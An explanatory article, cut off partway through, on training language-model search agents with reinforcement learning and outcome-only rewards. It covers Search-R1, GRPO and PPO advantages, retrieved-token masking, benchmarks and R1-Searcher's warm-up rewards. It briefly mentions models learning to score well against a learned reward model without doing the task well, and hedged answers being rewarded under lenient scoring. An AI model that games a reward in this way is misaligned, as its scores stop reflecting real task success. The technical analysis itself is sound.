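# Training language models to decide when to search, using rewards only for the final answer: what the approach relies on and where it is fragile

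## How language models came to use search engines, and how reinforcement learning trains them

A search agent is a language model that can query a search engine, read the results, and search again before answering a question. Since early 2025, researchers have trained such agents by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a question several times, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. No one labels which searches were good or whether the question required searching. The method combines earlier work on giving language models access to documents with earlier work on training them by trial and error.

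A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training on large amounts of text stores a good deal of factual information in the model's weights, the numbers that determine those probabilities. Parametric knowledge is what the model can answer from its weights alone. This knowledge does not extend beyond the training data, is sparse on obscure subjects, and comes without sources. When the model lacks the knowledge to answer a question, it usually produces a fluent answer anyway, which may be false.

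### One search before the answer

The usual remedy is to give the model relevant text along with the question. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, called this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. In their version, a program uses the question itself as the query, fetches the closest-matching passages from Wikipedia, split into 21 million chunks of 100 words each, and joins them to the question before the model writes anything. With these passages, a text generator of 400 million parameters gave exactly the right answer to 44.5% of the questions in Natural Questions, a standard test set, compared with 34.5% for a model of 11 billion parameters working without retrieved text. Users could update the answers by swapping in a newer copy of Wikipedia, without retraining the generator.

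*From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) still lists extra storage and extra computation per answer among the drawbacks of RAG. A more basic problem is that the program runs a search for every question. Asai, Wu and colleagues (2023) objected in *Self-RAG* that fetching a fixed number of passages, whether or not they help, can bring in off-topic text and make the answer worse.

The program also searches only once, which is not enough for some questions. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2022), in *Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions*, give the example "In what country was Lost Gravity manufactured?" A search on the question easily finds the Wikipedia article about Lost Gravity, a roller coaster, but the article does not mention where the ride was made. One first has to work out that a company called Mack Rides built it, and then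 search for Mack Rides. Because the question does not mention Mack Rides, a single search on it is unlikely to find the article about the company. Questions that need several facts found one after another are called multi-hop questions.

### Letting the model search: prompts, demonstrations and ratings

Trivedi and colleagues proposed IRCoT, a method that alternates between reasoning and searching. The model writes one sentence of reasoning, and the program uses that sentence as the next query and adds the new passages to those the model reads before writing its next sentence. With GPT-3 on the multi-hop set HotpotQA, IRCoT found 11.3 percentage points more of the needed paragraphs than a single search did. It required no training, only a small set of questions with reasoning that the researchers had written by hand. But the model does not decide when to search, because a search follows every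 sentence.

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) left that choice to the model. The researchers put six hand-written example trajectories into the prompt of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. A trajectory is one complete attempt at a question: the reasoning, the searches, the text that came back and the answer. The model then followed the same pattern on new questions. On HotpotQA, ReAct answered 27.4% exactly right, against 29.4% for the same model reasoning without search. In a sample of failures that the researchers checked by hand, invented facts accounted for 56% of the failures of pure reasoning and none of ReAct's. Reasoning errors made up 47% of ReAct's failures, including loops in which the model repeated the same thought and the same search, and another 23% came from searches that returned nothing useful. Six examples in a prompt were apparently not enough to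 teach the model to use a search engine well.

Separate research gives some reason to doubt how much models learn from such examples. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) found that ReAct's gains came from how closely the examples in the prompt resembled the task, and that trivial changes, such as using synonyms, could disrupt those gains. The experiments used planning tasks, so they apply to search only by analogy.

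If prompting is too weak, the model's weights can be changed through training, but this requires examples. *Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) needed only a handful of demonstrations per tool. Its model inserted candidate tool calls, including Wikipedia searches, into ordinary web text. A program ran the calls and kept a call only if including it and its result made the following text easier for the model to predict by at least a set margin, so no human judged whether a search was useful. The researchers then trained the model on the text with the remaining calls included.

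Toolformer generated each call in its training text independently of the others, so the text held no examples of one search building on another. At test time, the researchers allowed only one call per input. The model also did not reliably search when searching would have helped. Under normal settings, it made a call for only 8.5% of the questions in the WebQuestions dataset. When the researchers had it start a call whenever the call token was among the ten most probable, the rate rose to 100% and the score rose from 19.3 to 26.3.

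Asai and colleagues used a stronger model, GPT-4, to teach a model when to search. They asked GPT-4 whether looking something up would help with a given passage, along with similar questions about relevance and support, and collected between 4,000 and 20,000 labels of each type. They then trained a smaller model to reproduce these labels and used it to label a large training corpus. The final model learned from that corpus to emit a special token when it should retrieve. The researchers left the retrieved passages out of the training loss, so that the model learned only from the text it would have to write itself. Almost all later training of search agents uses this technique, called retrieved-token masking.

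*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) used reinforcement learning before either of these. It gave GPT-3 a text-only browser connected to the Bing search engine. A pre-trained model could not operate the browser because it did not know the format of the commands, so OpenAI collected about 6,000 demonstrations of people answering questions with it and trained the model to imitate them. People also compared about 21,500 pairs of the models' answers, and a second model, the reward model, learned from these comparisons to predict which answers people would prefer. Reinforcement learning then tuned the browsing model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. The reward already came only at the end of an attempt. The improvement was modest, with people preferring the tuned model's answers to the imitation model's 58% of the time. Sampling 64 answers from the imitation model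 and keeping the one the reward model scored highest did better, at 68%, and the best WebGPT system did not use reinforcement learning.

### How reinforcement learning works on text

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes its own text and learns from a score for that text, rather than learning to copy an example as in imitation learning.

1. Take a question and let the model write one or more trajectories, drawing each token at random according to its probabilities.
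2. Score each trajectory. The score is the reward.
3. Compare the reward with a baseline, an estimate of how well the model would ordinarily do. The difference is the advantage.
4. Change the weights slightly so that tokens with a positive advantage become more probable and tokens with a negative advantage less probable. Then start again with the changed model.

The model under training goes by the name of policy, written π with a subscript θ for its weights: a rule that gives each possible next token a probability. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the most common estimate of the direction in which to move the weights:

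$$\hat{g} = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\,\hat{A}_t\right]$$

For a language model, s is the text so far and a is the token that came next. The gradient term is the direction of weight change that raises that token's log-probability fastest, and the advantage A multiplies it. A large positive advantage pushes the token's probability up strongly, a negative one pushes it down, and a token with zero advantage adds nothing to the update. The average is over all the tokens in the batch.

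An outcome reward scores only the final answer. A process reward scores an intermediate step, such as a single search. A format reward scores whether the model uses the required tags correctly, regardless of the answer.

Two methods limit how far training moves the model. The first limits the size of a single update. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced PPO, which clips the ratio between a token's probability under the new policy and its probability under the old one. Once the ratio has moved past a narrow band around 1 in the favoured direction, moving it further does not improve the objective. The second method limits drift over the whole run. The trainer keeps a reference copy of the model, usually from before reinforcement learning began, and subtracts a penalty that grows as the policy's probabilities move away from the copy's. This is called the KL penalty because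 it measures drift with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Without it, a model can start producing odd text that happens to score well.

How strongly to penalize the model for moving away from the reference copy depends on taste and purpose. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) set the penalty's coefficient at 0.04. DeepSeek's later R1-Zero used 0.001 and replaced the reference copy with the current policy every 400 steps, so the model can move far from its starting point over the whole run. Some more recent recipes for mathematics, such as *AgentMath* (2025) and *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), drop the penalty to encourage exploration.

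### Where the baseline comes from: PPO and GRPO

PPO gets its baseline from a second neural network, the value model, which learns to predict the eventual reward from the text so far. This lets PPO give different advantages to different tokens in one trajectory. If the predicted reward rises sharply after a particular search, the tokens around that search get the credit. But the value model is usually about as large as the policy, so training needs much more memory and computation, and predicting the reward is hard when it comes only at the end.

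*DeepSeekMath* introduced an alternative, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, which does without the value model. For each question the policy writes a group of G trajectories. Their average reward serves as the baseline, and the advantage of trajectory i is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

that is, its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the model tries a question eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right trajectory has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If seven of the eight are right, the single failure gets −2.65 and each success only +0.38. The rarer result gets the stronger push.

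If all the trajectories in a group receive the same reward, this formula gives each an advantage of zero, and the model learns nothing from that question. *Reasoning Curriculum* therefore discards groups in which all attempts are right or all are wrong. The same problem arises when a model never manages a useful search on a hard question, because all eight attempts fail and provide no training signal.

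An outcome reward also gives every token in a trajectory the same advantage. If a successful trajectory contains one search that found the answer and one that was pointless, training makes both more probable. Over many trajectories, the pointless search should appear in failures about as often as in successes, so the increases and decreases in its probability should roughly cancel, but learning this way is slow and noisy. Working out which steps deserve credit or blame for a reward is called credit assignment.

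*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares PPO and GRPO on a mathematics benchmark. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at the usual default value of λ, a setting that governs how PPO computes advantages, but came close after careful tuning. In that comparison, the case for GRPO is mostly that it needs fewer computing resources and is more convenient. In search training, however, GRPO has been less stable than PPO.

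### What DeepSeek-R1 changed

Before 2025, developers commonly trained language models to imitate good examples and then applied reinforcement learning, often with a learned reward model, as in WebGPT. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 and an experimental model, R1-Zero, which skipped the imitation stage. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters that had only been pre-trained. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question, and GRPO used their rewards to update it. Simple rules determined the reward by checking whether a mathematical answer matched the reference or a program passed its tests. An equally weighted format reward was given for putting the reasoning between the right tags, but the content of the reasoning was not scored.

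Accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The responses grew longer, and the model increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches without being shown how. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for these tasks, including process reward models, because in its experience a model trained against one for long enough learns to score well without doing the task well.

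It is unclear how far this result should carry over to other skills. *DeepSeek-R1* notes that the pre-training data contained a lot of mathematics and code, including reasoning traces, so the base model could already generate plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select and strengthen. WebGPT's need for demonstrations suggests that a base model is less likely to produce search calls in an agreed format. R1-Zero's reasoning was also hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, which a reward for only the final answer does not penalize.

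Still, search was an obvious next step. Reasoning cannot recover a fact that the model's weights do not hold, and R1-Zero correctly answered only 30.3% of SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. *DeepSeek-R1* lists the model's inability to use search engines and other tools among its limitations, and adds that a suitable training environment is "not hard to build". Short factual answers are about as easy to check automatically as mathematical ones. Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Search-R1* that ordinary gradient-based training cannot pass its signal back through a search engine. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because it needs only the score at the end.

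### The questions and the scoring

Most of the experiments draw on the same seven public question sets.

| Question set | Type | Where the questions come from |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (NQ) | mostly single-hop | real queries that people typed into Google |
| TriviaQA | mostly single-hop | trivia enthusiasts |
| PopQA | single-hop | templates filled from a database, with many obscure subjects |
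| HotpotQA | multi-hop | crowd workers, who combined facts from different Wikipedia passages |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | multi-hop | templates over Wikipedia and its sister database Wikidata |
| MuSiQue | multi-hop | chains of single-hop questions, in which each step needs the one before |
| Bamboogle | multi-hop | 125 hand-written questions that Google's direct answers got wrong |

Researchers often train on a couple of these sets and test on all seven. In *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, for instance, Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025) count NQ and HotpotQA as in-domain (the training and test questions come from the same source) and the other five as out-of-domain.

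Papers on this topic commonly use three measures of whether an answer is right, sometimes as a test score and sometimes as the reward. Exact match (EM) gives 1 if the model's answer equals a reference answer after normalisation, and 0 otherwise. Normalisation typically removes capitals, punctuation and articles. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's words that occur in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's words that occur in the model's answer). Cover exact match gives 1 if the reference appears anywhere in the model's answer.

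If the reference answer to the roller coaster question is "Germany", the answer "Germany" scores 1 on all three measures. "In Germany" scores 0 on exact match, 0.67 on F1 and 1 on cover exact match. "Germany or Switzerland" also scores 1 on cover exact match, so training on this measure can reward hedging. Exact match gives such hedged answers 0, but it also rejects many good answers. Yao and colleagues read a sample of ReAct's failures on HotpotQA by hand and found that 29% were right answers whose wording did not match the reference.

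## Search-R1: search calls written as tokens and paid for by a correct answer

Search-R1 applies the R1-Zero recipe to search with few changes. Jin and colleagues kept the reward for a correct final answer and the instruction to reason between tags, but they let the model search partway through an attempt. When the model writes a search call, a surrounding program runs the search, inserts the results into the text and has the model continue. Later researchers often use Search-R1 as a baseline. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt it in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* to study its prompt, reward and training algorithm separately, and their scores are a useful check on the original ones.

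### One trajectory, step by step

Every trajectory starts from the same prompt, with only the question changed. The prompt instructs the model to reason between think tags each time it gets new information. If the model finds that it lacks some knowledge, it can write a query between search tags, and the results will appear between information tags. It can search any number of times, and once it needs no more information, it should give a short answer between answer tags. The tags are text labels in angle brackets, so training can raise or lower the probability that the model writes an opening search tag, as it can for any other word.

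Jin and colleagues left advice on how to solve the question, such as an instruction to search or to check one's work, out of the prompt because they wanted to see which habits training would produce. The prompt still mentions the search engine and describes when to use it, so a model is likely to search occasionally before any training.

The surrounding program then runs a short loop:

1. The model writes until it completes a closing search tag or a closing answer tag, or until it ends its text.
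2. If it has written a search call, the program extracts the query, sends it to the search engine and appends the three best-matching passages between information tags.
3. If it has written an answer, the trajectory is over and the program scores it.
4. If it has done neither, for instance because it left out a tag, the program appends the sentence "My action is not correct. Let me rethink."
5. Unless there was an answer, the model goes on writing, with everything so far in view.

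Each pass through the loop counts as one action, and the limit is four. A malformed action counts toward the limit, but the model gets another chance to earn the reward. Read literally, the published procedure stops after a fourth search without letting the model answer. But some of the trajectories that Jin and colleagues print contain four searches followed by an answer, so the actual program apparently allowed a final answer after the fourth action.

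One of the printed trajectories answers a question about the city and state where the singer behind the perfume Curious was born. The model reasons that it needs to find the singer and searches for "Curious fragrance information". The program pastes in a Wikipedia passage that says Curious is a Britney Spears perfume. The model then searches for "Britney Spears birthplace" and gets a passage that gives McComb, Mississippi. It now has the answer but searches once more, for "McComb, Mississippi location", before answering "McComb, Mississippi". This matches the reference, so the reward is 1. A comparison model, trained by reinforcement learning without a search engine, identified the singer as Beyoncé and answered "Houston", which scores 0.

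A multi-hop question like this one needs the first two searches, since the second query contains a name that the first search had to supply. Jin and colleagues describe the third search as the model verifying its answer. But in the reasoning just before it, the model sets out to find which city and state McComb, Mississippi is, which reads more like confusion than checking. Either way, the third search received the same reward of 1 as the two that found the answer.

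### The objective with a search engine inside it

Jin and colleagues train the model to make the following quantity as large as possible:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,r(x,y)\,\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right), \qquad \text{where } y \text{ is drawn from } \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x;\,\mathcal{R})$$

Here x is a training question, y is a trajectory, r is its reward, and the second term is the KL penalty, with a coefficient β of 0.001. The only new symbol is R, the search engine. The trajectory y now alternates between text from the policy and text from the search engine.

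The search engine is a separate program, and training does not change it. To see why the method still works, write out the probability of a whole trajectory. If the model sends queries q₁, q₂ and so on, and gets back results d₁, d₂ and so on, then

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t\,:\,I(y_t)=1} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \;\times\; \prod_k \mathcal{R}(d_k \mid q_k)$$

The first product runs over the tokens that the model wrote. The second gives the probability that the search engine returns those results for those queries. Taking the logarithm turns the products into sums, and the search engine's part does not contain the weights θ, so it drops out of the gradient with respect to θ. Training therefore requires the search results but no knowledge of how the search engine produced them.

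The symbol I in that formula is the masking indicator. I(yₜ) is 1 if the model wrote token t and 0 if the token came from the search engine. Jin and colleagues put it into the PPO objective like this:

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\sum_t I(y_t)} \sum_{t\,:\,I(y_t)=1} \min\Big(\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\Big)\right]$$

Here ρₜ is PPO's ratio of new to old probability for token t, Aₜ is the token's advantage, and ε is 0.2, so the clipping range is 0.8 to 1.2. If the model writes 150 tokens in a trajectory and the search engine returns 900, the sum covers only the model's 150 tokens, and the fraction in front divides by 150. The 900 retrieved tokens still influence training, because the model reads them before it writes the rest of its output, but the trainer does not adjust the weights to make them more or less probable. In the GRPO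 version of Search-R1, the mask also applies to the KL penalty.

The advantage has a simple form here. PPO has two settings that govern how far credit for a reward reaches back in time, and Jin and colleagues set both to 1. Leaving the small KL penalty aside, a token's advantage is then the final reward minus the value model's prediction just before that token:

$$A_t = r - V(x, y_{<t})$$

Suppose the value model predicts a reward of 0.3 before the first search and 0.8 once the passage with the answer has arrived. If the trajectory succeeds, the tokens of the first query have an advantage of about 0.7 and those of the final answer about 0.2. If it fails, the advantages are about −0.3 and −0.8, so training mostly penalizes what the model did after it had the evidence. These advantages are only as accurate as the value model's predictions.

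### A reward for the answer and nothing else

The reward depends only on whether the text between the answer tags exactly matches the correct answer. The number of searches, the wording of the queries and the quality of the passages do not count toward the score. Xu and colleagues point out that a missing answer earns zero, the same as a wrong one. Jin and colleagues used no learned reward model, for much the same reasons as DeepSeek. They also left out a format reward because the trained model already followed the tag format well, although the project's later release of trained models, *Search-R1-v0.3* (PeterJinGo, 2025), added one.

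A rule this strict can give a right answer no reward, as one of the printed failures shows. The model had to give the title of the debut album by the band Weezer that contained two hits named in the question. It searched once, found a passage about the band's self-titled first album, often known as "The Blue Album", and answered "Weezer". The reference answer is "The Blue Album", so the reward was 0. Jin and colleagues list this case under failures to break a question down or to resist irrelevant passages, but the search worked and the answer was right. During training, a zero like this would lower the probability of everything the model wrote in that trajectory, including the good query.

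### How the model learns to search without a score for searching

Since nobody scores the searches, a decision to search can only become more probable by way of the answers that follow it. Take a single question and simplify the model's choice to two options, searching first or answering at once. Let p be the probability that it searches. Its expected reward is

$$J = p\, q_{\text{search}} + (1-p)\, q_{\text{direct}}$$

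where the two q's are the chances of a correct answer after searching and after answering at once. Raising p by a little changes the expected reward in proportion to the difference between them:

$$\frac{dJ}{dp} = q_{\text{search}} - q_{\text{direct}}$$

Training favours searching on a question if the model answers it correctly more often after a search than without one, and favours answering directly if the model does worse after searching, perhaps because the retrieved passages mislead it. This holds whether both options usually succeed or both usually fail.

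The training algorithm does not know the two chances. It estimates the difference from a handful of attempts. GRPO makes the arithmetic easy to follow, and Jin and colleagues used five trajectories per question when they trained with it. (Search-R1 normally uses PPO, because GRPO learned faster but tended to collapse in long runs.) Suppose that three of the five trajectories search and two do not:

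| Trajectory | First decision | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | search | 1 | +0.82 |
| 2 | search | 1 | +0.82 |
| 3 | search | 0 | −1.22 |
| 4 | answer directly | 0 | −1.22 |
| 5 | answer directly | 1 | +0.82 |

The mean reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.49. A correct trajectory therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.6)/0.49, or +0.82, and a wrong one has an advantage of (0 − 0.6)/0.49, or −1.22. The advantages sum to +0.41 for the three trajectories that searched and −0.41 for the two that answered directly. The update makes searching a little more probable for this question and answering directly a little less probable, because two of the three trajectories that searched were correct, compared with one of the two that answered directly.

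These sums weight the first decision equally in every trajectory. In the actual objective, each token's weight also depends on how many tokens the model wrote, so the first decision counts for less in a long trajectory than in a short one. This changes the size of the push in this example but not its direction. The advantages in a group always add up to zero, so any total gain for searching is matched by an equal loss for answering directly.

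A single group gives only a noisy estimate of whether searching helps. If trajectory 2 had failed, say because the search returned the wrong page, the mean would be 0.4 and the sums would reverse sign, to −0.41 for searching and +0.41 for answering directly. Search-R1 can learn from such noisy estimates because it makes so many of them. A batch size of 512 over 500 steps gives 256,000 trajectories, even with one attempt per question.

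The model learns what to search for in the same way. Trajectories with better queries end in a correct answer more often, so training makes those queries more probable. The model also has to learn to read the results and to stop at a sensible point. While it still writes bad queries or misreads the passages, it gains little from searching, so training reinforces searching only weakly at first. As it gets better at using the results, searching leads to a correct answer more often, and training reinforces it more strongly.

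The push also depends on how often the model already searches. Training adjusts p indirectly, through the score (the logit) that the model assigns to each option before converting scores to probabilities. The effect of a small change in that score on the expected reward is

$$p\,(1-p)\,(q_{\text{search}} - q_{\text{direct}})$$

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when p is 0.01, so the average push is about 25 times weaker at the lower value, however useful a search would have been. If the model never searches, there is no push.

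### When every attempt scores the same

Now suppose the question is easy, such as the capital of France, and all five attempts are right. Every reward equals the mean of 1, so every advantage is zero. Three of the attempts searched for a fact the model already knew, which made them slower and cost more, but exact match gives them the same score as the two that answered directly. The update therefore doesn't change the probability of searching.

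Needless searches can become more common even without being rewarded, because the model uses the same weights for all questions. If searching helps on many hard questions, the updates from those questions can raise the probability of searching in general, and the easy questions do nothing to lower it. The extra search for McComb, Mississippi is a similar case within a single trajectory. It did not change the chance of a correct answer, so on average training would neither encourage nor discourage it.

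PPO does not avoid this problem, although its advantages are rarely exactly zero. If a model is sure to answer a question correctly with or without a search, a good value model predicts a reward of 1 in both cases, and the advantages shrink towards zero. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, a model trained with PPO made 1.96 searches per question on the three single-hop sets, while one trained with REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm, made 1.02. Both scored 0.520. A reward for the answer alone does not favour the model that searches less.

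The advantages are also zero when all five attempts are wrong. This wastes more information, because the attempts may have differed a lot. One may have found the right passage and misread it, while another guessed without searching.

### The experiments

Jin and colleagues trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters from Qwen2.5, Alibaba's family of open-weight models. They used both the base versions, which have only been pre-trained, and the instruct versions, which have been further trained to follow instructions. The training questions came from NQ and HotpotQA, and the test covered all seven question sets. The search engine was E5, which turns queries and passages into lists of numbers and returns the passages whose numbers are closest to the query's. Each search returned three passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The training ran on eight H100 GPUs.

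The comparison methods that used retrieval had the same search engine and the same number of passages. They included one-shot retrieval, IRCoT, and Search-o1, which also prompts a model to search while it reasons. Three other methods involved training. Supervised fine-tuning used the same training data and taught the model by imitation. R1-style reinforcement learning was run without a search engine. In rejection sampling, the instruct model made five attempts at each training question with the search engine and was then trained to imitate the attempts that ended in a correct answer.

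The scores below are average exact match over the seven sets. The researchers also ran most of the comparison with a 14-billion-parameter model.

| Method | 3B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, no search | 0.134 | 0.181 | 0.227 |
| IRCoT | 0.181 | 0.239 | 0.221 |
| Search-o1 | 0.255 | 0.206 | 0.310 |
| One-shot retrieval | 0.270 | 0.304 | 0.281 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.176 | 0.207 | 0.250 |
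| Reinforcement learning without search (base) | 0.229 | 0.276 | 0.357 |
| Rejection sampling | 0.265 | 0.348 | – |
| Search-R1 (base) | 0.303 | 0.431 | 0.479 |
| Search-R1 (instruct) | 0.325 | 0.385 | 0.433 |

With the 7B base model, Search-R1 scored 0.431, compared with 0.304 for one-shot retrieval and 0.276 for reinforcement learning without search. The gain over one-shot retrieval averaged about 8 percentage points on the single-hop sets and 16 on the multi-hop sets, as one would expect if the model had learned to search in several steps. On MuSiQue, the score more than tripled, from 0.058 to 0.196, but the model still got about four in five questions wrong.

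Not all of the improvement comes from searching. On NQ, reinforcement learning without a search engine raised the 7B model's score from 0.134 to 0.297. That model could not look anything up, so it must have become better at recalling what it knew, or at putting its answers in the short form that exact match accepts. The model used for one-shot retrieval did not have this training. The table does not include a model trained by reinforcement learning to answer from a single retrieval, which would have separated the value of learning to search from that of learning to answer. The comparison with reinforcement learning without search is cleaner because both models were trained this way. By that comparison, access to the search engine adds about 15 points for the 7B base model, 12 for the 14B and 7 for the 3B when the model is trained to use it.

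The 3B results are weaker. Search-R1 scored 0.303 from the base model and 0.325 from the instruct model, against 0.270 for one-shot retrieval. Most of the base model's gain was on single-hop questions. On Bamboogle it scored only 0.088, while the same base model trained without a search engine scored 0.224, a difference of about 17 of the 125 questions. The 3B instruct model did much better on Bamboogle, at 0.264. The base model may have done worse with search because it learned to copy answers from the results and lost some of its ability to reason through a question in steps.

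Jin and colleagues conclude that instruct models start higher and learn faster than base models, but that both end up at a similar level. This is true of the rewards during training. The test averages differ more, and neither type is consistently better. The base model scored 4.6 points higher at 7B and 2.2 points lower at 3B.

Differences of this size may partly be chance. When Xu and colleagues rebuilt Search-R1 with the same data and search engine, they got 0.403 for the 7B model and 0.289 for the 3B. The 7B result is still well above one-shot retrieval in the original experiments, but the 3B result is only two points above it, so the evidence for Search-R1 at that size is weak.

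Xu and colleagues also tried a prompt that drops the instruction to reason between think tags and tells the model to answer directly from the returned information. The average score rose from 0.403 to 0.422 for the 7B model and from 0.289 to 0.297 for the 3B. The gains are small but surprising, because the method is modelled on R1-Zero, which drew interest mainly for its long reasoning. For questions like these, good queries may matter more than long reasoning between searches.

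### Why one abstract reports a gain of 41% and another 24%

One version of the Search-R1 abstract gives an average improvement of 41% for the 7B model, and a later version gives 24%. Search-R1's score is 0.431 in both cases, but the baseline changed. One-shot retrieval scored 0.304, and 0.431 is just under 42% higher. The later version adds a comparison with rejection sampling, which became the strongest competitor at 0.348, and 0.431 is 24% higher than that. The later version's introduction still gives 41%.

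The 3B figure stayed at 20% in both versions, which fits this explanation. At that size, rejection sampling scored 0.265, slightly below one-shot retrieval at 0.270, so one-shot retrieval remained the strongest baseline. The best 3B Search-R1 model scored 0.325, 20% above that baseline.

The 24% figure is more informative because rejection sampling also trains the model on its own successful searches, so the comparison shows how much of the benefit can be had by collecting good attempts once and imitating them. Reinforcement learning also learns from failed attempts, and it keeps collecting new ones as the model improves. Even 24% probably overstates its advantage, because the rejection-sampling attempts came from the instruct model, while Search-R1 scored 0.431 when trained from the base model. Trained from the instruct model, it scored 0.385, 11% above rejection sampling.

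### What masking changed, and how searching grew

To test the mask, Jin and colleagues trained the 7B base model with and without it. The average score was 0.431 with masking and 0.343 without, and the masked version did better on all seven datasets. For the 3B base model, the average was 0.303 with masking and 0.262 without. The unmasked 3B model scored slightly higher on MuSiQue and Bamboogle, where both versions scored poorly.

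As the trajectory formula suggests, masking matters so much because without it the trainer treats the retrieved passages as if the model had chosen to write them. It makes them more probable after a success and less probable after a failure, so the model learns to avoid Wikipedia sentences that happened to precede a wrong answer. This does not help the model search, since it never has to write those passages. The retrieved text can also be much longer than the model's own, and then most of the update goes to tokens the model did not write. Masking adds about nine points here, but even without it the 7B model beat one-shot retrieval, 0.343 to 0.304.

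Search-R1 also reports how the 7B base model's behaviour changed during training. Over the first 100 steps, its responses became much shorter and the reward rose slightly as the model dropped filler words and adapted to the task. After that, both reward and response length rose substantially. The responses grew longer mostly because the model searched more often and each search added passages to the text. The number of valid search calls kept growing as training went on. The model was not rewarded for searching, so this growth is the clearest sign that a reward for correct answers can teach a model to search. It does not show that each additional search was useful, because the reward does not penalise searches that make no difference.

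In some of the printed trajectories, the model searches without much skill. One question asks which award the expansion of the magazine article "Is Google Making Us Stoopid?" was a finalist for. The model repeatedly searched for the question almost word for word, got passages about the article, and never looked for the book that grew out of it. It answered "National Magazine Award", but the reference answer is the Pulitzer Prize. In another trajectory, the model sent the same query twice in a row and received the same passage both times.

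### What the method assumes

Search-R1 needs questions with short answers that a program can check. Checking is easy for names, dates and places, but much harder for a report or an explanation, where two good answers may have hardly a word in common. Even short answers are hard to check when something has several names, as with the Weezer album. A few checking errors matter little if they are random. But if the reference answers consistently use one form, the model will also learn that form, and part of its higher score will come from matching the habits of the people who wrote them.

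The search engine also has to be good enough that searching improves the model's answers. The model trains with one particular engine, and if the results are poor, it may learn not to search. Jin and colleagues saw signs of this when they varied the number of passages per search for the 7B base model. The average score was 0.375 with one passage, 0.431 with three and 0.400 with five. With five passages, the reward rose fastest at first, but after about 200 steps it became unstable and gradually declined. The researchers suggest that a single passage too often misses the needed fact, while five bring in irrelevant text, which may teach the model to ignore the results. Searches must also be cheap, since hundreds of thousands of trajectories can easily require as many searches. The researchers made this affordable by searching a copy of Wikipedia on their own machines.

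Finally, even before training, the model must sometimes write a correctly tagged search call with a query that finds something useful, then turn the result into a correct answer. Jin and colleagues found that untrained base models followed instructions too poorly to include in the prompting comparisons, yet such models learned through reinforcement learning to search and answer in the required format. The Qwen2.5 base models must therefore have got enough attempts right by chance for training to build on, at least on NQ and HotpotQA, where one or two searches often suffice. Training would have far fewer successes to start from if the model rarely wrote valid search calls or the questions needed many searches in a row.

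## Getting a model to start searching: R1-Searcher, warm-up rewards and tags

A reward for correct answers cannot teach a model to search if the model never writes a search call. In Search-R1, the Qwen2.5 models wrote enough working calls from the prompt alone for training to build on, but not every model does. *MENTOR* (2025), for instance, reports that small models rewarded only for the outcome came to avoid their tools. Several groups have therefore added rewards for the first steps, such as making any search or writing the tags correctly.

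### R1-Searcher's two stages

Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *R1-Searcher*, divided the training into two stages. The first teaches the model to operate the search engine and ignores whether its answers are right. Each attempt earns

$$R_1 = \begin{cases} 0.5 & n \ge 1 \\ 0 & n = 0 \end{cases} \;+\; \begin{cases} 0.5 & \text{format correct} \\ 0 & \text{format incorrect} \end{cases}$$

where n is the number of search calls. The format is correct if the reasoning, the queries and the answer each stand between their own tags, the answer is short, nothing is garbled, and the model has not written any search results itself. An attempt that makes one pointless search and then gives a wrong answer in the right tags earns the full reward of 1. A correct answer without a search earns 0.5. Further searches add nothing, so the reward does not push the model to search over and over.

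An answer reward reinforces searching only weakly at first, because early searches rarely help. If searching raises the chance of a right answer from 0.20 to 0.22, the gain in expected reward is only 0.02. The search reward in stage one makes the gain 0.5 on every question, 25 times as large. Neither reward can reinforce searching in a model that never searches, so the prompt has to produce the first few searches. The search reward then quickly makes them common. Song and colleagues used only 350 questions for stage one, with 16 attempts at each.

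Stage two has 8,148 questions. It drops the search reward and scores the answer with F1:

$$R_2 = \frac{2 \times IN}{PN + RN} \;+\; \begin{cases} 0 & \text{format correct} \\ -2 & \text{format incorrect} \end{cases}$$

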